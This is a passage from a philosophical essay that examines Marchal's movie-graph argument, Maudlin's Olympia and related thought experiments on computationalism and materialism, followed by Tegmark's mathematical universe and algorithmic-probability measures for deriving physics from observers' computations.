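| The film supplies the signals that broken gates or severed links fail to send | A gate can't tell where a signal comes from, and the same activity gives the same experience |
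| Someone takes away the idle network, leaving only the projection | A part that does nothing during a process can go without changing the process |
| The audience leaves | A conscious process doesn't need anyone to watch it |
| Someone switches off the lamp | With no network left to act on, the light has no causal role |
| The film stops, and an observer moves past it instead | Motion is relative |

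Marchal pictures the last stages as a railway on another planet. The frames of the film stand beside the track, each with its own lamp, and passengers see a moving picture because the train carries them past 24 frames a second. The train can be empty, since nobody needs to watch. The train does nothing to the film, so it can be removed too, and so can the lamps, which leaves only a row of still pictures. If Alice's dream depended on physical activity, it would now depend on something in which nothing happens. Standish draws a slightly different absurd conclusion from the same series, that Alice would be conscious if and only if an observer was moving relative to the film.

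Some of these removals are more convincing than others. Marchal defends the removal of idle parts with everyday examples. A car that breaks down only above 90 miles an hour is good enough for a driver who never exceeds 80, and someone who uses only 990 of a computer's 1,000 processors can get rid of the other ten. His defence is plausible for gates that no longer do anything. But once the network is gone, the projected light is the only thing that still has Alice's pattern of activity. A materialist who has agreed that the dream depends on that pattern can say that the dream ends when the lamp goes out.

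Marchal has another argument that might answer this. If someone cuts a hole in the screen or the film, the rest of the picture continues as before. The hole can therefore grow until no film is left, and Alice's dream would have to depend on an empty projection. However, the rest of the picture continues only because no part of a projected picture affects any other. The same reasoning would imply that an illuminated sign can spell its word without any bulbs, since the bulbs can be removed one at a time without affecting those that remain.

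Other members of the list doubted that still frames could stand in for a process. Brent Meeker thought the argument went wrong by cutting a process into frozen moments and assuming that they keep everything that time requires. Abram Demski asked what would connect one moment to the next, and pointed out that relativity has no universal clock to put them in order. Marchal conceded that this exposed "a little weakness" in the railway version, though he had not meant to assume relativity. Meeker's complaint seems more serious, because no frame beside the track brings about the next, as each state of a working brain does.

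Marchal may not need these later stages, however. If a film computes nothing, the conflict already arises when the film supplies every signal to a network that is still there. The gates and beams then do what they did during the dream, but without carrying out the computation.

### Zuboff's scattered brain

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981) makes a similar point without computers. A young man's body is rotting, so his friends keep his brain in a nutrient bath and stimulate it to give him pleasant experiences. One night a drunken watchman splits the brain into its hemispheres. The friends consider joining the halves with wires, then with radio, but both would delay the signals. So they attach to each half a cartridge that plays a prearranged series of the impulses the other half would have sent. Each hemisphere now has its usual activity without any influence from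 the other. The friends see no reason to keep the halves in the same laboratory, or even to run them on the same day.

Ten centuries later, each neuron has its own bath and a person to look after it. A man named Spoilar then realises that one neuron could replace all the others of its type. If order and repetition don't matter either, one neuron of each type, firing once, would be enough for every experience anyone could have.

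At each stage a man named Cassander asks whether his friends have removed something essential, and he is most worried when they remove the causal connection between the hemispheres. They always reply with some version of "how would the neurons know?" Marchal relies on the same idea when he says that gates have no knowledge of one another. But a relation between parts can matter even if no part can detect it. Suppose ten runners each carry a baton a hundred metres. Each may run in exactly the same way whether the baton came from the previous runner or from a box beside the track, but a single baton travels the whole kilometre only if each runner hands it to the next.

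Someone who thinks that an experience is just a pattern of firing has little defence against Zuboff's story. A computationalist can reply that cutting the causal links destroys the program, because what happens in one half of the brain no longer determines what happens in the other. Maudlin's Olympia blocks one form of this reply, since it satisfies the program's table for every input although most of its parts are idle. Marchal suggests treating the film in the same way, by attaching idle machinery that would take over if anything departed from the recording. The right counterfactuals would then be true again, but the parts of the picture would be as disconnected as before. The suggestion therefore answers only a computationalist who requires the right counterfactuals and does not also require particular causal links.

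### Where the dream might stop

Bruno Marchal accepts that a replay of the film computes nothing. In an exchange with Jesse Mazer, Marchal (2009) wrote that a description of a computation can contain all the right information and still not be a computation, since it lacks the logical relation between the steps. The obvious reply to his argument is that the dream therefore ends when the film takes over, but he sees the lack of computation as a reason to give up physical supervenience.

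Anyone else who thinks the dream stops has to give it up too, or deny that the activity is the same. That denial is easier to defend here than in Maudlin's argument. Gates lit the beams in the first run and a projector lit them in the second, so the causes differ even if "activity" means only which beams are lit and when. The projector is a working machine that acts on the network, whereas Maudlin's strip of metal and rusting chains don't touch or pull anything. A materialist can therefore say that Marchal's two runs differ physically without appealing to what would have happened in other circumstances.

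This reply still faces a difficulty, because if Alice were awake, she would give the same answers in the exam and insist just as firmly that she was conscious. It would also be very strange if her experience vanished as soon as the projector supplied a single beam out of billions, so a defender of this reply probably has to say that the dream fades gradually or stops at some later point.

Kory Heath described such an intermediate case in reply to Marchal. A computer runs Conway's Game of Life on a grid large enough to contain conscious creatures, and stores the state of every cell at every step. It then runs the same history again, but applies the rules to only half the cells and copies the other half from the stored table. Heath thought that creatures in a fully computed grid would be conscious and those in a fully copied one would not, and asked about a creature whose brain was half computed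 and half copied. Meeker saw no relevant difference, because even in an ordinary run the processor, not the neighbouring cells, causes each cell to change. But the processor has to read a cell's neighbours only when it applies the rules, not when it copies from the table, so what happens to a cell depends on its neighbours only when it is computed.

A computationalist whose theory is based on causes can be more definite about Heath's creature. Each cell's next state depends on nine cells, including itself. Suppose the computer chooses at random, at every step, which cells to copy. If it copies half, then on average 4.5 of the nine cells that determine a computed cell's state were themselves computed one step earlier, so long chains of cause and effect still run through the grid. If it computes fewer than one cell in nine, the average falls below one, and such chains soon die out. This computationalist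 therefore has a reason to treat a few copied cells as harmless and an almost entirely copied grid as little more than a film. That explains why copying the first cell needn't end the creature's consciousness, but it doesn't settle exactly when the creature would stop being conscious.

Mazer proposed a definition of causal structure that fits this approach. A system's causal structure consists of which events that actually happen in it imply which others, given the laws it obeys. In a grid like Heath's, the states of a cell and its neighbours at step 106 imply the state of that cell at step 107. Two systems have the same causal structure if one can match up their events so that the same implications hold. By this test the film differs from the brain, because the pattern of light at one moment doesn't imply the pattern at the next, which depends on what the next frame contains. Mazer's definition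 doesn't mention possibilities that never occur, although the laws it relies on cover them too.

One could also say that the replay is conscious. Papaioannou (2006), in *Maudlin's argument*, lists this as a possible response to Maudlin. He sees no contradiction in a conscious recording, and there may not be one. But the version he describes allows any physical process to implement any computation, so, as in the dust theory, matter can't select which computation is realised.

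### Where the film came from

Standish has a different objection. The film had to be recorded from a brain running the dream, and a different dream would have produced a different film, so the film depends on the original experience. Standish thinks playing it back adds nothing to that experience and takes nothing away. George Levy had made a similar complaint about Maudlin, in a message that Papaioannou quotes. Before someone can simplify a machine for one run, they have to find out what the machine does on that run. Levy compared this person to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that seems to defeat the laws of thermodynamics only because people forget to count what the demon does.

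Marchal's defence, as Standish reports it, is that physical supervenience concerns a particular time and place, so saying that Alice dreamed last week doesn't settle whether she is dreaming now, while the projector is running. Standish answers that the experience belongs only to the original process, so the replay has no experience attached to its own time and place. That is reasonable for films, but if the activity really is the same on both occasions, his answer implies that an experience depends on the history of the activity as well as on the activity itself, and physical supervenience is false.

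The objection also doesn't apply to the lucky exam, because the particles weren't copying anything. Standish said in 2008 that lucky Alice was conscious. If he is right about both cases, a series of signals that arises by chance can produce an experience, but the same series from a projector can't, only because the experience has occurred before. Marchal introduced the film to remove the luck, but the lucky case helps to answer this objection.

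### Alternatives in other branches

Standish's main objection is that the alternatives a machine doesn't use may happen elsewhere. If the many-worlds interpretation is true, other branches of reality contain the same machine with different inputs. Even a sealed machine with no inputs will have errors and noise, so in some branches one of its gates will misfire. A misfire affects the later states of a working network, whereas a film goes on showing the frames it already contains. The network and the film can therefore match in one branch and still differ physically when all the branches are taken together. Physical supervenience and computationalism would then be compatible.

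Standish doesn't think this preserves primitive matter's role in selecting the computation. He counts a many-worlds universe as robust, so step seven already applies to it. A materialist who relies on other branches to avoid step eight must therefore answer step seven, while step eight still applies to one who believes in a single small universe.

This reply works only if the branches contain every experience that the dovetailer would produce. Telmo Menezes questioned this in a comment on Standish's blog post *Movie Graph Argument Revisted*. Standish answered that many-worlds physics realises every solution of the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, and so runs every computation somewhere. That goes beyond the usual many-worlds interpretation, in which a single solution describes the whole universe and all its branches are real. How much those branches contain would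 depend on how the universe began. Quantum mechanics also gives the branches different weights. If those weights determine what people should expect to experience, matter still plays part of the selecting role, even if every experience occurs somewhere. Marchal would have to rule this out with his invariance lemma.

Standish also offers a reply that doesn't depend on other branches. He suggests that a computation may be conscious only if it takes input from a partly random environment, in which case a sealed network like Alice's could never have dreamed. He points out that real dreaming brains are full of random noise. But a computer could store a list of random numbers in advance and take exactly the same steps as one that received them from outside. If only the second would be conscious, then running the right computation isn't enough, and a patient who said yes to the doctor would stay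 conscious only if the new brain got its noise from outside.

In his memoir, Marchal admits that he is "no longer satisfied" with his presentation of the film argument and finds Maudlin's better in some respects. He suggests that neither would be needed if someone recovered the laws of physics from computations alone, because Occam's razor, the principle of not assuming more than one needs, would then be enough to dispense with a concrete universe. In a 2017 Everything List discussion titled *Maudlin's Computation and Consciousness*, he wrote that he had found a way to cut the argument at step seven.

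## Whether physics depends on computation rather than the reverse

Suppose Maudlin and Marchal are right that two machines can go through the same physical activity while only one of them runs a conscious program. It doesn't follow straight away that numbers are more basic than atoms. Marchal gets there through several further premises, some of which he leaves unstated. Written out in order, the inference is this:

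1. There is a level at which a digital replacement of a person's parts would leave their experience unchanged.
2. The physical activity of whatever runs a computation doesn't fix which experience, if any, goes with it.
3. If so, an experience belongs to a type of computation and not to any physical run of it.
4. Arithmetic contains every computation, whether or not anything physical runs it.
5. Therefore arithmetic contains every experience that a computation could produce.
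6. What people should expect to experience next depends on all the computations that pass through their present state, wherever these occur.
7. Therefore correct physical predictions must come from weights on the computations in arithmetic.
8. Therefore a primitive physical universe would explain nothing that anyone observes.
9. Nobody should assume things that explain nothing.
10. Therefore nobody should believe in primitive matter, and what we call matter is an appearance to computing minds.

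Line 7 is the epistemological reversal, about what justifies a physical prediction, and line 10 is the ontological reversal, about what fundamentally exists. Someone could accept line 7 and still believe in primitive matter. If the dovetailer ran on primitive pebbles, knowing about the pebbles wouldn't help anyone inside the computations predict how a pencil falls. Marchal's step seven supports the epistemological reversal for a universe big enough to run the dovetailer. He intends step eight to extend it to universes of any size, since arithmetic contains the dovetailer's whole run even if matter doesn't. He needs both step eight and Ockham's razor for the ontological reversal.

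Neither reversal would require deriving the whole world from arithmetic. In his memoir, Marchal counts as physics only what every possible observer would have to find, so the Moon's existence is a matter of geography rather than physics. He also treats number theory as more basic than minds. On his account, physics depends on the correct statements that machines could make about themselves, which he takes to be part of number theory. A 2013 seminar abstract from IRIDIA, his Brussels laboratory, describes part of the mind-body problem as turning into a "body problem" in pure arithmetic.

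### From activity to types of computation

Premise 3 assumes more than it appears to. If physical activity at a given time doesn't fix an experience, something else must help fix it, but that could also be physical. For example, two coins may match atom for atom although only one came from the mint. Whether a coin is genuine therefore depends on more than its present state, but it doesn't follow that a genuine coin could be made of nothing. Maloney likewise replies to Maudlin that experience depends on a machine's idle parts, which are also physical, as well as its moving ones.

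Marchal defends the premise by arguing that the physical activity behind an experience can be reduced as far as one likes, and to nothing for a dream. If nothing physical happens, only the type of computation is left. But Olympia's armature still moves, so Olympia shows at most that very little activity is enough. The activity reaches zero only in the late stages of the film argument, which a materialist has good reasons to reject.

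Standish points out an odd consequence of letting one thing contain every experience. In a classroom, Alice's experience can't change unless something in the room changes, so her experience supervenes on the room. But the room doesn't determine a single experience, because Alice, Bob and the teacher are all having different ones. The dovetailer is like a classroom with every possible pupil in it. It already includes every experience, so a difference between two experiences is never a difference in the dovetailer. The same must be true of arithmetic. So on Marchal's view, arithmetic doesn't replace matter as what selects the conscious computations. Nothing selects them, and "Why am I having this experience?" becomes a question about which pupil is asking.

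### What could matter add?

A materialist can insist that an experience needs both the right type of computation and some matter to run it. Marchal responds by asking what the matter adds. His argument, which he made to Clark over several messages, amounts to a dilemma.

Suppose a computer could calculate whatever matter adds. If consciousness turned out to need the electric fields around neurons, for example, a program could simulate those fields too. The doctor would then have chosen too coarse a substitution level, and the correct program would be longer, because it would include the fields. But arithmetic also contains the longer program, so matter would still add nothing that arithmetic lacks.

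Suppose that no computer could calculate what primitive matter contributes to consciousness. Marchal thinks every digital brain replacement would then leave that contribution out, and a patient who says yes to the doctor offering one would lose it. In that case computationalism is false. Marchal told Clark that matter could be more fundamental than mathematics only if it had "magical" attributes, which no Turing machine could emulate.

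He made an exception for anything that first-person indeterminacy could supply, and randomness is the obvious example. People who repeatedly go through the Washington and Moscow machine end up with diaries that look random to them, although the process is deterministic. If the process never ended, almost all the diaries would contain sequences that no program could produce on its own. So although no program can calculate a truly random sequence, a materialist can't escape the dilemma by proposing that matter adds randomness.

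The first half of the dilemma works well against anyone who thinks that matter contributes some further physical detail. The second half has a gap. A digital replacement is itself a physical object, so it might have something that no computer could calculate. If matter adds only the fact that something physically happens, the doctor's computer has this as much as the brain did. Clark made nearly the same point. Marchal had argued that if people were made of matter, they would die when the doctor threw the matter away, and Clark replied that the computer is made of matter too. Marchal answered that the question was about primary matter. But if there is any primary matter, brains and computers both consist of it, so Clark's reply still works.

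It may also be a mistake to ask whether a physical run is computable. A program can calculate everything that happens when a kettle boils, but the calculation won't include an extra line for the kettle's existence, because existing isn't another thing the kettle does.

Marchal can still object that if a computation needs matter to be conscious, arithmetic contains computations that match ours step for step but have no experience. He accuses Clark of turning them into zombies. One of them includes a counterpart of Clark who writes, by the same reasoning, that brains consist of matter. This is uncomfortable for Clark, because his reasoning would have led him to the same belief about himself even if it were false. The materialist's best answer is that a computation nobody runs doesn't believe anything, just as a fictional detective's certainty that he exists gives readers no reason to doubt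 their own existence. Whether that answer is good enough depends on whether the computations in arithmetic are more like people or like fictional characters.

### Whether arithmetic runs anything

Anyone who accepts ordinary mathematics must accept premise 4 in one sense, since even weak axioms prove that each halting computation exists. When Marchal pointed this out, Clark replied that proving an answer exists isn't the same as having it. If it were, he wrote, Giuseppe Peano, whose axioms for arithmetic are standard, would have been Silicon Valley's first billionaire. In Clark's view, nothing changes or does anything without matter.

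Marchal offered to show him how to write a polynomial equation that emulates a computer. As a simple illustration, a program tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds a number whose square is 49. It halts on its eighth try, because x² = 49 has the solution x = 7. The equation has that solution whether or not anybody runs the program, but the solution doesn't record the seven failed tries. Mathematicians can write much larger equations whose solutions encode every step of a run, but it isn't obvious that such a solution is an event.

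*The Mathematical Universe* (Tegmark, 2007) gives a reason to doubt that change over time explains the difference between a running computer and an unchanging number. Einstein's physics allows us to view the universe as an unchanging four-dimensional whole, with time as one of the dimensions. Tegmark compares it to an entire videotape instead of a single frame. He argues that a computer could simulate such a universe by storing all the four-dimensional data, without working through its history, and that the inhabitants should feel just as real.

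If physical time is like that, a materialist can't exclude arithmetic merely because it is timeless. The steps of an arithmetical computation have an order, and each follows from the one before by a rule. But Tegmark's stored universe is much like Marchal's film, and anyone who thinks the film isn't conscious will doubt that the stored inhabitants feel anything. Marchal can't use the stored universe either, since he agrees that a description of a computation isn't a computation. He has to say that the rule distinguishes the two. A materialist will answer that in a working brain each state also causes the next, which is more than following from it by a rule.

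Arithmetical realism implies that a computation's steps stand in the right relations to one another. Marchal must also assume that performing the computation requires nothing more than those relations. Neither the Church-Turing thesis nor the patient's yes to the doctor includes this assumption. It would be hard to reject if step eight had shown that physical activity contributes nothing at all, but Olympia doesn't support that part of step eight.

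### Requiring a physical run

A computationalist can reject the assumption by making physical running part of what "performing a computation" means. Maudlin does this by defining computationalism as a thesis about physical systems, which are conscious when they are "actually running" the right program. According to Svozil's *The Church-Turing thesis as a guiding principle for physics*, the physicist Rolf Landauer similarly regarded all computations as physical processes, and therefore as subject to the laws of physics. Svozil also quotes a passage arguing that people can build calculators and do mental arithmetic because physics happens to permit physical models of adding and multiplying, and that mathematics and logic can't explain this ability.

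This requirement doesn't look ad hoc. An ad hoc assumption serves only to rescue a theory, and Landauer wasn't trying to rescue computationalism about consciousness, while Maudlin was trying to refute it. The doctor's patient also takes the requirement for granted, having agreed to a computer that somebody will switch on. If the computations in arithmetic were enough, the patient would survive in some form without the operation. Marchal accepts something close to this, since in his memoir he asks readers to show, as an exercise, that computationalism and a running dovetailer together entail a form of immortality. The patient might still want the operation to wake up in the same hospital as their family.

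Anyone who adopts this requirement still has to say what counts as a physical run. Olympia is a problem for the most obvious answer, that a machine must follow the program's table on every input. Barnes's active causes and Klein's dispositions are two attempts at a better answer. If either succeeds, a computationalist can hold that the same program would be conscious in neurons, silicon or water tanks, but not when nothing runs it.

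Clark thought the fact that cyanide in the bloodstream ends consciousness was direct evidence that consciousness needs matter, and challenged Marchal to explain it. Menezes answered that on Marchal's hypothesis the body and the poison are both by-products of a reality that nobody observes directly. Meeker's reading was that the poison only keeps Marchal's consciousness from appearing in this branch of the multiverse. Menezes's reply meets the objection, because Marchal agrees that brains and poisons are lawfully connected with experience and denies only that they are basic. But the reply relies on an explanation Marchal has yet to give of why the computations in arithmetic should give cyanide this effect.

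### If there are no numbers

Marchal's arithmetical realism is easy to accept because it is a thesis about truth, and hardly anyone doubts that there is no largest prime. Even nominalists, who deny that abstract objects such as numbers exist, can usually agree, perhaps by reading this as a claim about what follows from certain axioms. But on that reading, arithmetic contains nothing that could have an experience. To get from true statements to experiences, Marchal needs arithmetic to be real in a stronger sense than he officially assumes, though he may not need the Pythagorean claim that only numbers exist.

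He told Clark that computationalists already rely on whole numbers, if only to define "digital" and "program". They do, but people also rely on degrees to describe how hot an oven is, and the temperature scale doesn't heat the oven. His memoir makes a different argument, against the view that mathematical truths are conventions. He recalls that the Pythagoreans hid the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, and asks why anyone would hide a convention. This argument is weak because conventions can have consequences that nobody chose. People invented the rules of chess, but a player who finds a winning line in a popular opening may well keep it secret.

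If ultrafinitists are right, arithmetic cannot contain the dovetailer's endless run. How much this helps a materialist depends on where the numbers end. If it takes 10¹⁵ bits to store a simulated brain, a number that codes one state of that brain has about 3 × 10¹⁴ digits. If the numbers end well short of that, arithmetic contains no human minds. If they end far beyond it, arithmetic is finite but still contains an enormous number of human lives. Standish's remark about large finite universes then seems to apply to arithmetic too, and the limit might change the weights only slightly.

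### What Ockham's razor can remove

Even if lines 1 to 8 are all correct, a primitive universe might exist and have nothing to do with anyone's experience. Logic can't exclude this, so the ontological reversal depends on the razor. Marchal makes this clear in his 2004 paper, where he says that a weak form of the razor removes the concrete universe once step eight has deprived it of explanatory power. In his memoir, he writes that he assumed computationalism and so "refuted materialism". That is too strong, because the razor is advice about which theory to prefer, and it could show that matter is redundant but not that it doesn't exist. Standish concludes more cautiously that no primitive computer has an explanatory or causal role in the physics we observe.

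Marchal compares a material brain that selects one computation from all those in arithmetic to the particles in David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics, which pick out one world from the many that the equations describe. The comparison is good, and it also suggests why Occam's razor rarely settles such disputes. Physicists who accept Bohm's particles think they are needed because the many worlds alone fail to explain what we see. A materialist thinks the same about matter and the computations in arithmetic, and has little reason to give up matter until someone shows that the computations alone can explain what we see.

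But if lines 1 to 7 are sound, a failure to recover the laws of physics from computations would show that computationalism is false, because computationalism is one of the premises for line 7. It wouldn't restore matter as the explanation of those laws. A materialist who wants to keep computationalism therefore has to find a fault earlier in the argument. The most promising candidates are premise 3, which detaches experience from physical runs, and premise 4, if "contains" has to mean "performs".

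### Why Maudlin and Marchal part ways

Maudlin and Marchal could both be right, although they resolve the conflict between computationalism and materialism in opposite ways. Maudlin says that computationalism is false, while Marchal says only what follows if it is true. Marchal, who keeps his own opinion private, admits that convinced materialists can read his work as a rejection of computationalism, but he adds that most of them are computationalists and so would have to give up one of their views.

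Marchal assumes computationalism, so he would be changing the subject if he dropped it halfway, whereas Maudlin is asking whether to believe it. Maudlin also argues that computationalists have particular trouble giving up supervenience. They usually defend their view by imagining that someone's neurons are replaced one by one with silicon parts that pass on the same signals. People agree that the patient would stay conscious because they assume that experience depends on the pattern of activity. Maudlin objects that if an untouched strip of metal can end a toothache, we can't know what might happen when copper wires replace the nerve fibres.

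This applies to Marchal's lectures too. Marchal asks his audience whether they would survive his dropping a pencil, then getting an artificial heart, and so on up to an artificial brain. Each yes assumes that a part matters only for what it does. He could reply that gradual replacement requires experience and activity to go together only in ordinary brains, not in anything as strange as Olympia. This reply has some force, because Maudlin's evidence for supervenience also comes from ordinary brains. But anyone who wants to know whether the reversal is true, not just whether it follows from computationalism, needs a reason to believe computationalism, and Maudlin has weakened the most familiar one.

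Marchal thinks that Maudlin "missed the reversal" because he didn't notice that his argument works at every substitution level. If someone objects that Olympia's program is too coarse and proposes to simulate the brain's chemistry instead, one can build another Olympia to run the chemical simulation. Marchal is right about that, but it doesn't refute Maudlin's proposal. Maudlin suggests that consciousness may depend on electrochemical structure or patterns of causes themselves, which a simulation needn't have at any level.

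### Tegmark's mathematical universe

Tegmark reaches a conclusion that sounds like Marchal's without any premise about consciousness. He assumes that there is an external reality completely independent of humans. A complete description of it would have to make sense to aliens or computers that lack our concepts, so it couldn't rely on words like "particle", which he calls baggage. That leaves only abstract entities and the relations between them, which is what he means by a mathematical structure. One of his examples has two elements, with 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 1 + 0 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. If we rename the elements "even" and "odd", we get the rules for adding even and odd numbers, but the structure is the same. He holds that structures with all the same relations are the same structure. So, on his view, if a complete theory matches the world perfectly, the world is itself a mathematical structure.

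A believer in primitive matter will reject the last step, because two things with matching relations are identical only if they consist of nothing but relations. Tegmark replies that any non-mathematical extras would have no observable effects. Like Marchal, he concludes that matter is redundant.

Tegmark proposes that every mathematical structure exists physically and that we live in one that can contain observers. He uses this to explain why our universe obeys these equations and not others. Marchal's physical world, by contrast, isn't any single structure, because infinitely many computations pass through each person's present state. Tegmark also doesn't think the universe is a computation. His computable universe hypothesis requires only that a halting program could compute each of the relations that define the structure, which leaves open whether a program could generate the universe's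 history.

Tegmark suspects that a complete description of our multiverse would fit on a memory stick, and finds it absurd that the multiverse's reality could depend on whether the stick exists. *The Tao of It and Bit* (2013) objects that a stored description is not enough for a universe, because a string of bits means nothing without a language for decoding it. The string "0" can specify any universe in a suitable language, but specifying that language takes another language, and so on. The same problem arises when a rock is said to perform any computation under a suitable interpretation of its states. This is a good objection to the view that the stick creates a universe, but Tegmark can answer that the structure exists with or without the stick, and that many strings can describe it, just as "four" and "IV" name the same number.

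*And the math will set you free* (2015) raises an objection that is harder to answer. Very many structures can contain simulations of any Turing machine, so Tegmark's hypothesis predicts only that our universe is complex enough to simulate intelligences like us. If minds are computations, these simulations also put a copy of each person's present state into countless structures, so Tegmark faces Marchal's problem with the pencil. Tegmark acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out how to calculate what an observer in his multiverse should expect to see next.

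## Whether physical laws can be recovered from computations alone

Someone who believes in primitive matter can say that a dropped pencil will fall because matter runs only the continuation in which it falls. Marchal has given up that explanation, so he needs a measure, a rule that assigns weights to all the computations passing through a person's present state. Under the right measure, continuations that obey physical laws would outweigh those that break them, but Marchal doesn't supply one.

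### Most continuations are disorderly

Suppose a diary records a person's experience in binary digits. If the next 1,000 digits follow a pattern, a program much shorter than 1,000 bits can print them. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible continuations and fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits. So fewer than one continuation in 1,024 has a program that saves more than ten bits, and almost all the rest look like noise.

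Giving every continuation the same weight is the most obvious choice for a dovetailer that prints every binary sequence, but it would make physics impossible, because past order would be no guide to the future. Let 0 stand for a falling pencil and 1 for a rising one. Half of all sequences that begin with a hundred 0s continue with another 0, so someone who had seen a hundred pencils fall should give even odds that the next will fall.

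### Giving short programs more weight

The usual alternative gives each program a weight of 2^(−length), with length measured in bits. Ray Solomonoff proposed this kind of weighting in the 1960s as part of a general theory of prediction. The algorithmic probability of a record is the total weight of the programs that print it, or equivalently the chance that a computer would print it if coin tosses supplied the program. The computer must detect where a program ends, so no complete program can be the beginning of another. This keeps the total weight from exceeding 1.

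Of the 2⁴⁰ possible tapes of 40 bits, 2³⁰ begin with a given 10-bit program and 2¹⁰ begin with a given 30-bit program. If the computer ignores whatever follows a complete program, the shorter program runs on 2²⁰ (1,048,576) times as many tapes. Giving every tape the same weight therefore favours short programs.

Suppose the 10-bit program prints a history in which a pencil always falls. (A program for real physics would be much longer, but only the difference in length matters.) A 30-bit program prints the same history except that the pencil rises at one moment, which the extra 20 bits specify. Each 30-bit program of this kind has about a millionth of the 10-bit program's weight, but there are about a million of them, one for each moment, so together they weigh the same. If no other programs existed, the pencil would have an even chance of rising at one of those moments, but only about one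 chance in two million of rising at any given one. Each time the pencil falls, the program in which it rises at that moment is ruled out.

### Standish's weights for the dovetailer

Standish applies this weighting to the dovetailer. He groups programs that perform the same computation for their first k steps, counting both what they do and what they would have done in other circumstances. The weight of a group is the sum of 2^(−length) over every program that ever runs a member of the group, including programs that do so indirectly, as an interpreter or a dovetailer does. The weights of the groups add to infinity because each group keeps splitting into smaller ones as k increases, but Standish points out that one can still divide the weight of a later state by that of the state before it.

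Standish doesn't discuss a problem caused by dovetailers. A dovetailer runs every program, so it adds the same weight to every group. Suppose the shortest dovetailer has 100 bits, and the shortest program that makes the pencil fall without also making it rise has 300. If we count only these two programs, falling has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ + 2⁻³⁰⁰ and rising has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The lawful continuation, falling, is ahead by only one part in 2²⁰⁰. Standish could exclude dovetailers from the sum, but he would need a reason, since the dovetailer created the need for weights.

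Standish also says that his measure is the same whichever universal machine one uses to define it. To show this, he rewrites the measure in terms of itself, with coefficients that are supposed to depend only on how he groups the programs. But the coefficients still contain the programs' lengths, which can differ from one machine to another.

### The choice of machine

The algorithmic probability of a string can differ enormously between universal computers. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller takes an ordinary universal computer and a string of a million coin tosses. The string almost certainly has no short program, so its algorithmic probability is about 2^(−1,000,000). He then defines a second computer that prints the string if the first bit of its program is 0, and passes the remaining bits to the ordinary computer if the first bit is 1. This second computer is still universal,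 but it gives the string a probability of more than one half. If the string described a future full of white rabbits, that future would be more likely than not on the second computer.

The probabilities that any two universal machines assign to a string differ by at most a constant factor, which is the same for every string, however long. Any program for the ordinary computer also runs on the rigged one with one extra bit, so the rigged computer gives every string at least half its ordinary probability. The ordinary computer can also imitate the rigged one, but needs about a million extra bits. The constant factor acts like an initial bias that enough evidence will overcome, though this can take a very long time when the factor is 2^(1,000,000).

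The reference machine reintroduces a form of selection because it determines which experiences are likely, much as matter was supposed to determine which computations are conscious. A materialist could propose that the physical universe is the reference machine, and ask Marchal what else could determine the choice of machine.

Müller tried to remove the dependence by weighting the computers themselves and averaging over all of them. The rigged computer is hard to imitate, so perhaps it should get little weight. To find the weights, he imagined feeding random bits to a universal computer. After reading a few bits, the computer treats the rest of its input as some other computer would. The random bits therefore produce a random walk from one computer to another. If the walk spent a definite share of its time at each computer in the long run, these shares could serve as the weights.

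Müller proved that no such shares exist for the set of all computers. He constructed an endless chain of universal computers in which each one turns into the next with a probability that rapidly approaches 1, so the walk can follow the chain and never return. Some smaller sets do have well-defined shares, but systematically renaming the output strings of any such set gives another that is just as good, so someone still has to choose between them. He argues that every other attempt to avoid this choice will fail for the same reason. This is plausible, but his theorem covers only the random walk.

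### Müller's theory of observers without a world

Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, accepts this limitation and tries to build as much physics as possible on what remains. His is the most developed independent theory that starts from observers instead of a world. An observer state is all the information in an observer at a given moment, conscious or not, written as a finite string of bits. At each subjective moment the string gains one bit. Müller's postulate is that if the string is now x, the chance that the next bit is b is

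P(b | x) = P(xb) / P(x),

where P is a version of algorithmic probability and xb is x followed by b. No universe, law of nature or clock appears in the formula. Müller means these chances to be objective, so an insect walking over the edge of a table will probably fall whether or not it can form expectations.

The theory predicts only what holds for every universal machine, so it usually gives no exact probabilities. Anyone who calculates with a particular machine has to use the same one throughout. Müller compares this to the earlier change from Newton's theory, which predicts what will happen, to quantum theory, which predicts only probabilities. His own theory predicts only what follows from every probability rule in an infinite family.

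He first proves that regularities tend to persist. Suppose a program can check whether a regularity has held so far, and the regularity can always hold for one more step. Then the chance that it fails at the next step, given that it has always held, approaches zero as the record grows. This is because some program prints an endless history that obeys the regularity, and that program keeps its full weight however long the record becomes. The possible exceptions share a limited total weight, and each is ruled out once the step at which it would have occurred has passed.

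Müller's proof implies that if the lawful program has 10 bits, the chances of failure at successive steps add up to no more than 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9. So at most 693 steps can have a chance of failure of 1 per cent or more. For a 30-bit program the limit is 2,079 steps. On a machine that needed a million additional bits for the same program, the limit would be about 69 million. Regularities eventually dominate on every machine, but the theory does not determine how soon.

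This result is also an average over everyone who has seen the regularity hold, while the postulate makes each observer's chances depend on their exact state. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) shows how much this difference can matter. Two people watch the sun rise every day. One also receives random digits and becomes confident that the sun will always rise. The other receives digits from a black box that has no claimed connection with the sun, and for some sequences of digits, that person can come to expect strongly that one day the sun won't rise. Müller's theorem implies that such people have a shrinking share of the total weight, but it doesn't guarantee that the regularity will continue for any one of them.

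### Apparent worlds and other people

Müller's main result explains why observers would seem to live in an external world. It applies to any world whose probabilities a computer could calculate, given a rule for finding an observer's record inside it. McQueen and Müller state that there is a probability of at least 2^(−K) that the observer's chances will approach the ones this world implies, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates those implied chances. This minimum is 1 in 1,024 if K is 10 and about one in a billion if K is 30, so it is higher for simpler worlds.

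However, the minimum probability the theorem guarantees for any particular world is usually low. With a K of 100 bits it is about 1 in 10³⁰, and the theorem doesn't favour our laws over others of similar length. Müller accepts that the particular laws an observer finds are a matter of chance. If he is right, we can explain why there are simple laws at all without being able to derive gravity.

A theory that begins with one observer's state also has to explain why people agree. Suppose your apparent world implies that your friend will almost certainly see the sun rise tomorrow. Her own chances depend on her state, not on your world, so the postulate doesn't guarantee that she will. Müller proves that her own chances converge with those your world implies if her state contains much more information than the program that calculates what you will see her do. He expects this to be true of the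 people we ordinarily meet. He uses the term "probabilistic zombies" for those whose own chances differ from the ones an outsider would assign them, though they need not lack experience.

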